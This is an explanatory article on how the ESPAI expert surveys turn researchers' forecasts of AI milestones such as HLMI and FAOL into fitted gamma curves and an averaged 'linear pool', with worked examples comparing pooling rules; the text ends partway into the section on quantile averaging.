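# Combining individual forecasts of AI milestones into one cumulative curve

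## The surveys and the curves they publish

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach various milestones. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it with co-authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The headline milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly the point where machines can do everything that human workers do, better and at lower cost. For each milestone, AI Impacts publishes a single curve showing the probability of arrival by each year, but most readers see only one point on it. For the 2023 survey, that point is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 if science continues undisrupted (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

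Grace and her co-authors turned each person's answers into a separate curve, averaged the 1,714 curves, and found that the average reaches 50% in 2047. That year is neither the most common answer nor the median respondent's answer, and the method could have produced it even if nobody had named it.

Secondary sources tend to leave this out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, gives the finding as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047". The word "median" is defensible there, but a reader will probably take it to mean the middle one of 1,714 individual estimates. In the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain that they computed every median they report from the averaged distribution, so each is the median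 of the average curve and not of the individual estimates.

### Reading a forecast curve

A cumulative distribution function (CDF) is a curve that gives, for each date, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. If T is the unknown arrival date, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It can rise or stay flat but never fall, because if HLMI has arrived by 2045, it has also arrived by 2050.

An imaginary respondent in 2023 puts the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. These are three points on her CDF, which gives the probability of arrival by each year. Reading the curve in the other direction, from a probability to a year, gives a quantile, so her 10% quantile is 2030 and her 90% quantile is 2090. Her 50% quantile, 2045, is her median year. She thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, which is a weaker claim than expecting it in 2045.

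The median year leaves out most of what she believes. She puts a 40% chance on the fifteen years from 2030 to 2045 and another 40% on the forty-five years after that, so her forecast has a long right tail. A second respondent who gave 10% by 2043, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2048 would have the same median year but a very different view of the next two decades.

The headline also leaves out the shape of the published curves. In the 2023 results, the average curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the survey's other question about general human-level performance, the average curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The FAOL curve is so flat that a small change in the averaged probabilities would move its median year by many years.

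### What the respondents answer

The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. They are also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do a job counts even if no employer has bought it. Finally, they are asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which rules out delays from a war or a collapse of research. The forecasts are conditional on this assumption, although people rarely mention it when quoting them.

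FAOL uses occupations where HLMI uses tasks. It arrives once people could build machines to do the work of every occupation "better and more cheaply" than a human. The instructions about jury members and feasibility are the same, but the FAOL question lacks the assumption about undisrupted science. Respondents first predict when machines could take over the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and predict a date for it, before answering the FAOL question. The two milestones look nearly identical, but the FAOL medians are more than half a century later in every round.

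No respondent's forecasts enter both curves. Of the 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, these numbers are smaller than the total because the software randomly assigns each person only some of the questions. Some readers have suspected that many people skipped the hard questions, but the *FAQ* reports that on average 96% of those who saw a standard question answered it.

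The survey also uses two formats for questions about dates, called framings. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent receives three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and states how many years it will take to reach each. The imaginary respondent above would write 7, 22 and 67 years. Under the fixed-years framing, the respondent receives three horizons and states a probability for each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the horizons for HLMI as 10, 20 and 40 years, for which the same imaginary respondent would write something like 20%, 45% and 75%. For FAOL the last horizon is 50 years, which matches the 10, 20 and 50 that Grace and colleagues describe as usual across the survey. The paper on the 2016 round lists 10, 25 and 50. Each respondent is randomly assigned one framing, with about half the sample under each, and keeps it for the whole questionnaire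 to limit confusion.

Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on a CDF. The framing only determines which three points the survey collects, so it would make no difference for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Real respondents, however, give later dates when the years are fixed. In 2017 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged over both, and the published curves still combine the two.

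People under the fixed-years framing don't state a median year unless one of their three probabilities is exactly 50%. The imaginary respondent who writes 45% at 20 years and 75% at 40 has a median somewhere in between, and estimating it requires a fitted curve. About half of the individual curves behind the 2047 figure have a median year that the respondent never stated.

Besides HLMI and FAOL, the 2023 questionnaire covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, coding an entire payment-processing site and fine-tuning a language model without help. Each respondent saw four of them, so each task received around 250 forecasts. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, if it chose to. Grace and her co-authors processed these answers the same way as those on HLMI, so every date in their chart of milestones is the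 median of an average curve.

### How the averaged curve came into use

Surveys of expert opinion on the arrival of human-level AI go back at least to 2009. The best-known predecessor of ESPAI is the survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012–13 and described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They reported summary statistics of the answers and did not build an average curve. That is a natural choice when every respondent answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, because each reply to the 50% question is a number of years and an analyst can take the median.

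The 2016 survey needed a more complicated method, because half of its respondents had given probabilities instead of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each person's three points, which put both kinds of answer in the same form. They then averaged the curves and called the result the "Aggregate Forecast", or mixture distribution. Their first figure shows it over a random selection of the individual curves. The aggregate curve reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45, which gave the HLMI date of 2061.

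They also changed the definition of the headline milestone. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines able to handle most human professions at least as well as "a typical human" does. The 2016 definition requires machines to beat people at every task and to cost less. Grace and her co-authors pointed out that, other things being equal, the easier definition should produce earlier dates. The first averaged curve therefore used a harder milestone, so a difference between its median and the earlier survey's could reflect the new definition, the averaging, or both.

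The later rounds used the same method. AI Impacts describes the 2023 aggregate forecast as the average of gamma CDFs, one for each respondent, and the journal paper applies the method to both the 2022 and the 2023 data. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalyzed the 2023 answers, making several changes to the method. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces his report and the open-source code that lets anyone rerun the numbers.

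### The four rounds

The table gives the design and headline results of each round. The median years for the first three rounds come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues. Those for the fourth come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which covered the results when AI Impacts released them in September 2026.

| Round | Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | Median year, HLMI | Median year, FAOL |
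|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some of these figures appear elsewhere in slightly different form. Portfolio gives the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059, probably because of rounding, since the journal paper also describes that forecast as 37 years away. For FAOL, the original paper gives the 2016 forecast as 122 years in its text and 120 in its abstract, and the 2136 in the later paper matches the abstract. A difference of a year or two doesn't matter on curves this flat.

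In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 it widened the pool to six venues, which accounts for most of the jump in sample size. Grace and her co-authors found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues, so the wider pool probably does not explain the earlier dates. The 15% response rate for 2023 is based on 18,459 working email addresses. For the fourth round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. The analysis excluded people the organisers had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

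AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from round to round, so its medians are about as comparable over time as any in this field. The median date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the roughly sixteen months between the second and third rounds, and by another 5 in the fourth. Grace and her co-authors tested the 13-year drop among respondents who had stated years directly and found it statistically significant (p = .0001). The median date for FAOL moved less steadily. It became 28 years later in 2022, then 48 years earlier in the third round and another 18 years earlier in the fourth.

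Calendar years understate how much the HLMI forecasts have changed. A group that always thought HLMI was 45 years away would have said 2061 in 2016 and 2069 in 2024. The actual 2024 forecast was 2042, which was 18 years away, so the expected wait shrank by 27 years while the date moved by 19. When the forecast moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, the wait still fell from 45 years to about 37.

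The fourth round is harder to compare with the earlier ones than the table suggests. Portfolio's summary of the report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers the sample and the headline dates but not how the analysts combined the answers. If they used the 2016 method again, the change from 2047 to 2042 reflects a change in what researchers said. If they adopted some of Adamczewski's revisions, the new method could also have shifted the date, in either direction. The respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so 2042 reflects what AI researchers expected then.

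## From three answers to one respondent's curve

Half of the respondents to an ESPAI timing question give years and the other half give probabilities, so their raw answers cannot be averaged together. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the 2023 answers about HLMI. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years framing, they were 10%, 30% and 50% for horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years.

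A curve solves this problem because it gives a probability for every year. Once each respondent has a curve, an analyst can read off everyone's probability for 2047, including respondents who were asked about 2033, 2043 and 2063. Curves also remove some smaller mismatches. The last horizon differs between HLMI and FAOL, and Grace and colleagues describe this difference as a mistake in an earlier round that they kept for consistency. The horizons also run from the survey date, so "within 20 years" meant 2042 to someone answering in 2022 and 2043 to someone answering in 2023.

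The drawback is that the curve contains more than the respondent said. Respondents typed three numbers into text fields and never saw the curve that analysts later drew through them. Adamczewski thinks it may be better to look at the raw answers instead of the curve for a single question in a single framing.

### Fitting a gamma curve

All the published ESPAI results up to 2023 use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, the shape k and the scale θ. Its CDF is

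F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) · ∫ x^(k−1) · e^(−x) dx, integrated from x = 0 to x = t/θ

where t is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve approach 1 as t grows. The scale is in years and only stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every quantile. The shape determines how the probability builds up. At k = 1 the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that the milestone has not arrived yet, stays constant. Above 1 that chance starts near zero and rises, and below 1 it is highest at the start.

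A gamma curve puts no probability before the survey date and can have a long right tail. Both features are sensible for a forecast of this kind, but many other families have them too. Adamczewski points out that the survey papers never justify choosing the gamma, and he knows of no strong argument for imposing any particular family.

To choose k and θ for one respondent, Grace and colleagues used least squares in the first round, and the later rounds kept it. If the respondent's three pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the software looks for the k and θ that minimise

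S = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The errors here are differences in probability, even for respondents who answered in years.

Suppose a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%, the same as the median answers above. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 years nearly matches these answers, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 52.8. At the years the respondent named, the curve gives 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4%. A least-squares fit, with a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years, is slightly better. It misses each answer by roughly half a percentage point, while the first curve misses the last answer by 1.6 points.

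Most sets of three answers don't fit as well. θ stretches all the dates by the same factor, so k alone determines both the ratio of the 50% date to the 10% date and the ratio of the 90% date to the 50% date. In the example those ratios are 4 and 2.5, and k = 1.5 gives 4.05 and 2.64. But a respondent can choose the two ratios independently, so one value of k can match both only by luck.

No gamma curve passes through all three answers of the imaginary respondent from the previous section, who said 7, 22 and 67 years. A curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after 51 years, 16 years earlier than she said. A curve through her last two reaches 10% after 4 years, 3 years earlier than she said. The least-squares fit is a compromise, with quantiles of about 6, 23 and 60 years. The curve that enters the average therefore reaches 90% in 2083, although her answer was 2090.

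### What squared error lets through

A distortion of seven years in a 67-year forecast is mild. Adamczewski found much larger ones when he plotted a range of the 2023 fits against the answers behind them. The typical fit was acceptable. In the worse fits, he noticed that the curve tended to match two answers well and miss the third badly, although a compromise would have fit all three tolerably. The badly missed answer was always the one at 10% or 90%.

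In one of his examples, the respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The fit nearly eliminates the 10% chance he left for the milestone taking longer. It raises the odds by a factor of 777, from 9:1 to about 7,000:1.

This follows from the arithmetic of squared error. No curve can rise above 100%, so it can overshoot a 90% answer by at most 0.1, which adds at most 0.01 to S. Once the curve is close to 100% at that date, raising it further adds almost nothing to S, and the software can use both parameters to fit the other two answers. The same holds in reverse for a 10% answer, because no curve can fall below 0%. An error at the 50% answer can add up to 0.25, so the fit stays closer to that answer.

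Adamczewski argues that the right criterion for this kind of data is log loss, also called cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [ pᵢ · log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · log(1 − F(tᵢ)) ]

Each term is smallest when the curve's probability equals the respondent's. Log loss differs from squared error near 0 and 1, where it grows without limit if the curve approaches certainty and the respondent did not. The curve in the 150-year example and a curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50% are both off by ten percentage points, so squared error penalises them equally. Log loss, measured from its minimum in each case, penalises the first more than 25 times as heavily.

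When he refitted the gamma curves with log loss, the extreme cases went away. He informally estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses, and that most of the other fits are much the same with either loss function.

### Curves that pass through all three answers

Even with a better loss function, the gamma family has only two parameters, and adding a third doesn't necessarily help. Adamczewski experimented extensively with the generalised gamma, which has three, and concluded that it can't match three arbitrary points either, though he has no proof.

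His own solution is a set of "flexible" distributions. They use interpolation, so the curve passes exactly through the given points and takes a simple, smooth shape between them. They can match any number of points, and the user can set a lower or upper bound on the dates. The full mathematics is proprietary, which is a drawback for a survey that wants others to check its results, but he has released the fitted curves. He published the analysis code on GitHub, under the username tadamcz, in the repository *espai*. It offers a choice of gamma, Weibull, generalised gamma and two interpolating families, with a separate setting for the loss function.

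After he fixed both problems, the aggregate curve hardly moved. Switching from squared error to log loss made almost no visible difference, and switching from gamma to flexible curves made only slightly more. Weibull and generalised gamma curves also had little effect. He has "high" confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but rates their numerical impact as "minimal".

This is good news for the published headline dates, and I see no reason to doubt it, since anyone can rerun the comparison.

 

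It is much weaker evidence about the individual curves. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and acceptable fits outnumber the bad ones. Adamczewski suggests that the larger number of acceptable fits may explain why the effect is so small, but says he doesn't fully understand it, because several of the errors he plotted are clearly skewed to one side. The individual curves need to be right for anyone who wants to study one person's forecast or count the respondents who put the chance of HLMI after 2100 above 5%, and the curve for the respondent with the 99.98% misrepresents that person's view.

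Individual curves are least reliable outside the range of the questions. The 2023 median for HLMI is 24 years after the survey, between the 20-year and 40-year horizons. The median for FAOL is 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years questions went no further than 50 years. For the roughly half of FAOL respondents who were asked those questions, the probability used in the average for 2116 comes from the tail of a fitted curve, more than 40 years beyond the last horizon.

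The median answers to those three FAOL questions were 0%, 2% and 10%. Suppose one person gave exactly these answers. A gamma curve through the last two reaches 50% after about 160 years and a Weibull curve through them after about 140, and the person's answers give no reason to prefer either curve.

AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds. That code still includes the gamma as an option, so the plan doesn't show which kind of curve was used for the 2042 figure from the fourth round.

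### Which answers the analysts removed or changed

Before fitting curves, Grace and colleagues removed answers that could not be points on a CDF or that they could not read as numbers. The counts below cover all the timing questions, including those about occupations and narrow tasks.

| Reason for removing the answer | 2022 (of 5,218) | 2023 (of 17,793) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell over time | 92 | 555 |
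| Probabilities summed to 100%, from someone who gave falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |

The analysts removed 4.2% of the answers in 2022 and 7.6% in 2023, assuming no answer appears under two headings. The 555 answers with falling probabilities came from 206 people. Another passage in the same appendix gives the number of people as 196, but the difference is too small to matter for the curves.

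Falling probabilities are a logical error, since a CDF can never fall. The second row of the table covers a likely cause. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years may mean three cumulative probabilities, which would be valid. Or they may have split 100% between three periods, in which case they think arrival within 50 years is certain. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which the person meant from the numbers alone, so they removed such answers only when the same person had given falling probabilities to another question.

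They corrected other answers instead of removing them. For example, they changed "2033" to 10 where the answer should have been a number of years, and "<20" to 20.

### Respondents who answer "never"

Under the fixed-probabilities framing, some people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2022 the analysts replaced these answers with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. In 2023 they used 100,000,000 years, and Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the size of this value.

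The raw averages in Adamczewski's tables suggest that few people answered "never". For FAOL, the mean answers for 10%, 50% and 90% are about 508,000, 784,000 and 1,010,000 years, against medians of 40, 70 and 100. With about 390 people in that group, a single entry of 100,000,000 adds about 258,000 years to the mean. The means therefore appear consistent with two people answering "never" at 10%, three at 50% and four at 90%. The same calculation for HLMI gives about four people at 90% and none at 50%.

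The value used for "never" makes no difference, partly because of small numbers and partly because the fit minimizes squared error. Suppose a respondent gives 30 years for 10%, 80 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, with "never" coded as 100,000,000 years. Any gamma curve that fits the first two answers is practically at 100% by then, but overshooting the third answer adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The least-squares curve therefore reaches 90% after about 170 years. Coding "never" as a billion years would give the same curve, because the fit effectively discards that answer. Under log loss, the coded value would matter a great deal, since overshooting would carry an enormous penalty.

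Respondents can't answer "never" under the fixed-years framing. The closest they can come is 0% at all three horizons, and at least 15% of this group gave 0% for FAOL even at 50 years. A respondent who expects FAOL in 2150 gives the same three answers as one who thinks it impossible. Three zeros have no best-fitting gamma curve, because moving the curve later always reduces the error a little more. The date at which the fitted curve rises therefore depends on where the software starts searching and when it stops.

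### Curves that level off below 100%

A curve could represent such doubts directly if it were allowed to stop short of certainty. The simplest version multiplies an ordinary CDF by a constant:

G(t) = c · F(t), with c between 0 and 1

Here c is the probability that the milestone ever arrives, and F describes when it arrives if it does. For a respondent with c = 0.8, the curve levels off at 80%, so "never" is a correct answer to the 90% question. A respondent with c below 0.5 has no median year.

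A gamma curve can't do this. The constant Γ(k) in its formula makes the total probability over all future dates equal to 1, so F(t) approaches 100% for every k and θ. A very large scale can delay the approach for thousands of years, but it also flattens the early part of the curve, where the respondent may have given definite answers. Weibull and generalised gamma curves also approach 100%, so the small differences Adamczewski found between families don't show how a curve that levels off below 100% would have changed the average.

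But c is hard to estimate from three answers. Take a respondent who gives 5%, 10% and 22% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with shape 1 and scale 195 years gives 5.0%, 9.7% and 22.6%, and reaches 50% after 135 years. A curve with c = 0.4, shape 1 and scale 66 years gives 5.6%, 10.5% and 21.2%, and never reaches 50%. Both are within a percentage point of every answer. Telling them apart would require a fourth question about how likely the respondent thinks the milestone is to ever arrive.

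## Averaging the probabilities at each date

Once every respondent has a curve, combining them takes one step. For each year, the analysts read off every respondent's probability that the milestone has arrived by then, and take the ordinary average:

F(t) = (1/n) · [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Here Fᵢ(t) is the curve of respondent i and n is the number of respondents. Statisticians call this rule the linear pool, or linear opinion pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work on merging forecasts, traces it back at least to Stone in 1961. Respondents can have different weights in the general version, and *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states the standard conditions that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and that the weights sum to 1. All of ESPAI's published curves up to the 2023 round are linear pools that give every respondent the same weight,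 1/n.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the aggregate as an "equal mixture" of the fitted gamma distributions. This means that F(t) is the probability of getting a date by year t if we pick one respondent at random and then draw an arrival date at random from that person's forecast. Respondent i is picked with probability 1/n, and the date then falls by year t with probability Fᵢ(t). Adding up these products over all respondents gives F(t). For the 2023 survey, half of the dates drawn this way would fall by 2047.

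Anyone who adopts the pool as their own forecast is reasoning as if one respondent had the right curve and each were equally likely to be that person. Nobody has to believe this literally, but the assumption explains most of the pool's behaviour.

In the fixed-years framing, the average of the raw answers is already the linear pool at the three horizons, so this part of the pool can be checked without fitted curves. Adamczewski reports averages for HLMI of 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between the last two crosses 50% after about 35 years. Grace and colleagues get 34 years from the fitted curves for the same half of the sample, so in this case the fitting changed the estimate very little.

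### An example with three respondents

Suppose a survey has only three respondents, whose median dates for HLMI are 5, 20 and 80 years away. Each has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with shape 1:

Fᵢ(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the respondent's median in years. The gaps between them are large but not absurd. Among the people who stated years for HLMI directly in 2023, at least 15% put the 50% point 7 years away or less, and at least 15% put it 50 years away or more.

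| | Probability at 20 years | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year respondent | 94% | 0.8 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| 20-year respondent | 50% | 3.0 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| 80-year respondent | 16% | 12.2 years | 80 years | 266 years |
| Linear pool | 53% | 1.8 years | 17.3 years | 142 years |

The pool's probability at 20 years is the average of 94%, 50% and 16%. Its dates, in the last row, are the years at which the averaged probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, not averages of the dates above them.

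The pooled median is 17.3 years, lower than both the middle of the three respondents' medians (20 years) and their average (35 years). The pooled probability reaches 50% before year 20 because, at year 20, the respondent with a 5-year median gives a probability 44 points above 50%, while the respondent with an 80-year median gives one only 34 points below.

The three medians do not determine the pooled median. Suppose the 80-year respondent keeps her median but rules out arrival in the first 60 years. Her probability at 20 years drops from 16% to zero, which lowers the pooled probability at that date from 53% to 48%. The pooled median moves from 17.3 to 22.6 years, past the middle respondent's median, although no individual median has changed. In general, the pooled median only has to lie between the earliest and latest individual medians. Knowing every respondent's median year would therefore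 not be enough to reconstruct the 2047 figure.

### Who shapes which part of the curve

The earliest forecasts dominate the start of the pooled curve, and the latest dominate the end. The pooled probability reaches 10% after 1.8 years, when about three quarters of it comes from the 5-year respondent and the other two respondents' probabilities are still close to zero. It reaches 90% after 142 years, and the 80-year respondent accounts for about 98% of the remaining 10 percentage points.

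Changing one forecast at a time shows the same thing. If the 5-year respondent halves all her dates, the pool reaches 10% after 1.1 years instead of 1.8, but its 90% date stays at 142 years. If the 80-year respondent doubles all her dates, the 90% date moves to 278 years, while the 10% date moves by less than a month. Either change shifts the pooled median by only two or three years.

The raw answers from 2023 show how much a minority can contribute to the early part of the curve. In the fixed-years framing, the median answer for HLMI within 10 years was 10%, but the average was 18.3%. At least 15% of the group answered 50% or more, which accounts for at least 7.5 of the 18.3 points. For FAOL within 10 years, at least half the group answered 0%, but the average was still 6%. A fairly small group with very early dates could therefore produce most of the 10% that the published curve gives for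 HLMI by 2027, so that figure isn't necessarily the typical researcher's estimate.

The late end is more extreme. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the average HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so the first 30-point rise takes 16 years and the next takes 63. The average FAOL curve reaches the same levels in 2051, 2110 (the published median is 2116) and 2843. The average can't reach 80% until the curves of people with very late forecasts have risen most of the way, which takes centuries for some of them.

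I would not put much weight on the year 2843, when the averaged FAOL curve reaches 80%. Roughly 7% or more of the respondents in that average gave FAOL 0% at every horizon, and their fitted curves depend largely on the software. These respondents could account for a large part of the remaining 20%.

The pool is also wider than the middle respondent's forecast. The 20-year respondent's 10% and 90% dates are 3 and 66 years away, while the pool's are 1.8 and 142. In relative terms, the pool is wider than any of the three forecasts, since its 90% date is 78 times its 10% date, compared with 22 times for each respondent. The extra width comes from disagreement, because the pool includes both one person's near dates and another's distant dates. Whether the extra width is desirable depends on how good the individual forecasts are. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if each expert's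 range already has the right width, the linear pool's range is too wide.

A pool can have a different shape from every forecast in it. *Forecast combinations* points out that a pool of normal distributions can have skew, fat tails and several peaks. Suppose one respondent is certain that HLMI is 5 to 10 years away and another that it is 40 to 50 years away. Their pool rises to 50% by year 10, stays there until year 40, and then rises to 100%. Every date between those years is a median of the pool, even though both respondents are sure that HLMI will not arrive then. Adding one more respondent could put the median at either end of that range.

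With hundreds of respondents, the curve has no completely flat stretch, but it can be nearly flat. The average FAOL curve in Adamczewski's rerun rises about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, and more slowly after that. At half a point a year, raising or lowering everyone's probability by one point moves the date the curve reaches a given level by about two years.

### What happens as time passes without arrival

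Twenty years go by in the three-person example, and HLMI has not arrived. Someone who had adopted the pool as their forecast now has to condition it on this fact. If s is the number of years that have passed, the updated probability of arrival by a later year t is

F(t | no arrival by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and it has a side effect that the formula doesn't make obvious. The three respondents no longer count equally. Each one's new weight is proportional to the probability they had given to what actually happened:

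wᵢ = (1 − Fᵢ(s)) / [(1 − F₁(s)) + … + (1 − Fₙ(s))]

The 5-year respondent had given a 6% chance to a wait of at least twenty years, the 20-year respondent 50%, and the 80-year respondent 84%. Dividing each figure by the sum of the three changes the weights from one third each to about 4%, 36% and 60%.

| Years passed without arrival | Weight of 5-year respondent | Weight of 20-year respondent | Weight of 80-year respondent | Further years until the pool reaches 50% |
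|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17 |
| 5 | 22% | 37% | 42% | 25 |
| 10 | 13% | 38% | 49% | 32 |
| 20 | 4% | 36% | 60% | 42 |

The last column rises only because the weights change. Each respondent's forecast of the remaining wait stays the same, because an exponential curve gives HLMI the same chance of arriving in each coming year if it hasn't arrived already. The 20-year respondent therefore always thinks HLMI is 20 years away, however long she has waited. The pooled chance of HLMI arriving within the next year still falls, from 5.7% at the beginning to 2.3% after twenty years without it.

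This makes sense under the mixture reading. If one respondent's curve is right and nobody knows which, each year that passes without the milestone is evidence against the respondents who expected it early.

Surveying the same three people again would give a different result. Suppose each has learned only that HLMI has not arrived. They would repeat their original answers of 5, 20 and 80 years, and the analysts would again give each person a weight of one third. The new pool would reach 50% after another 17 years, compared with 42 for the conditioned version of the old pool, because a new survey restores the early forecaster's full weight regardless of how inaccurate her last forecast was.

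Real respondents also see which problems AI systems have solved in the meantime, and this can move their forecasts earlier even though HLMI hasn't arrived. The 2016 curve, for example, reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% in 2061. Conditioning it on non-arrival through 2025 lowers the chance of HLMI by 2061 from 50% to 44% and moves the median later, to the year when the original curve reaches 55%. The medians in the new surveys moved earlier instead.

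The contrast is sharpest between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 curve gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, so it put little probability on dates before October 2023, and conditioning on HLMI not having arrived by then would have made the median slightly later. Grace and colleagues instead found a median 13 years earlier, and ChatGPT had launched between the two surveys. An old survey curve is therefore a poor substitute for a new survey, even when it is correctly updated for the time that has passed.

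However, successive rounds don't follow the same people, so the pooled forecast can change because people changed their minds or because different people answered. To separate the two, AI Impacts also set up a "matched panel" in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a different team's 2019 follow-up, and asked them the same questions as before.

### The case for a plain average

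The linear pool is easy to explain, and anyone who has the individual curves can reproduce it in a spreadsheet. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls it "arguably the simplest of all reasonable pooling methods". It has no settings that an analyst could adjust after seeing the outcome. The average never falls, because none of the individual curves do. The method also works with curves that level off below 100%. If one of three respondents thought there was a 50% chance that HLMI would never arrive, and the other two were sure that it would, the pool would level off at 83%.

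Equal weights are harder to defend on their merits. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, and the pool gives their curves no more weight than anyone else's. But the analysts have no good basis for other weights, because HLMI has not arrived and nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Grace and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the narrower milestones could show how reliable individual experts were, since respondents expected many of them within a decade. In the 2023 round, however, each person forecast only four of these tasks, which provides little evidence of anyone's reliability. Equal weights at least avoid favouring researchers whose views the analysts share.

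Averaging probabilities has the practical advantage of handling answers of 0% and 100%. Changing one of 1,714 respondents' answers from 0% to 100% moves the average by only 0.06 percentage points. Some other rules can't handle such answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines the logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the odds, only for forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability. ESPAI data don't meet that condition. Adamczewski found that many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year, and that many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves. The disadvantage of averaging probabilities is that the result barely changes when someone lowers a 1% answer to 0.1%, even if they have good reasons.

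The linear pool also gives consistent answers however the analysts group the dates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses the term "eventwise-independent" for the underlying property, which is that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities people gave to that outcome. In the three-person example, the average probability of arrival is 37.5% for the first ten years and 15.7% for the next ten. These add up to 53.2%, which is also the pooled probability for the whole twenty years. Taking the median probability each time would give 29% for the first decade and 19% for the second, which add up to 48%, but 50% for the two decades combined.

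Readers can subtract one point on a published average curve from another to find the probability that a milestone arrives between those dates. The average HLMI curve in Adamczewski's rerun reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so it gives a 30% probability that HLMI arrives between those years. The respondents' own curves also give that period an average probability of 30%.

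## Averaging dates, taking medians and pooling odds

Instead of averaging the probabilities, analysts who have everyone's curves could average the dates at which the curves reach each probability, take the middle respondent's figure, or average the odds. The table applies each rule to the three respondents from the previous section, whose curves are exponential with medians of 5, 20 and 80 years.

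| Pooling rule | Probability at 20 years | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 53% | 1.8 years | 17.3 years | 142 years |
| Quantile averaging | 33% | 5.3 years | 35 years | 116 years |
| Pointwise median | 50% | 3.0 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 59% | 2.9 years | 16.3 years | 44 years |

Every row uses the same forecasts, but the 50% date ranges from 16 to 35 years and the 90% date from 44 to 142 years.

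### Averaging the dates

Quantile averaging, which statisticians also call Vincentization, starts from a probability instead of a date. For each probability p, the analyst finds the date Qᵢ(p) at which respondent i's curve reaches p, and averages these dates:

Q(p) = (1/n) · [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)]

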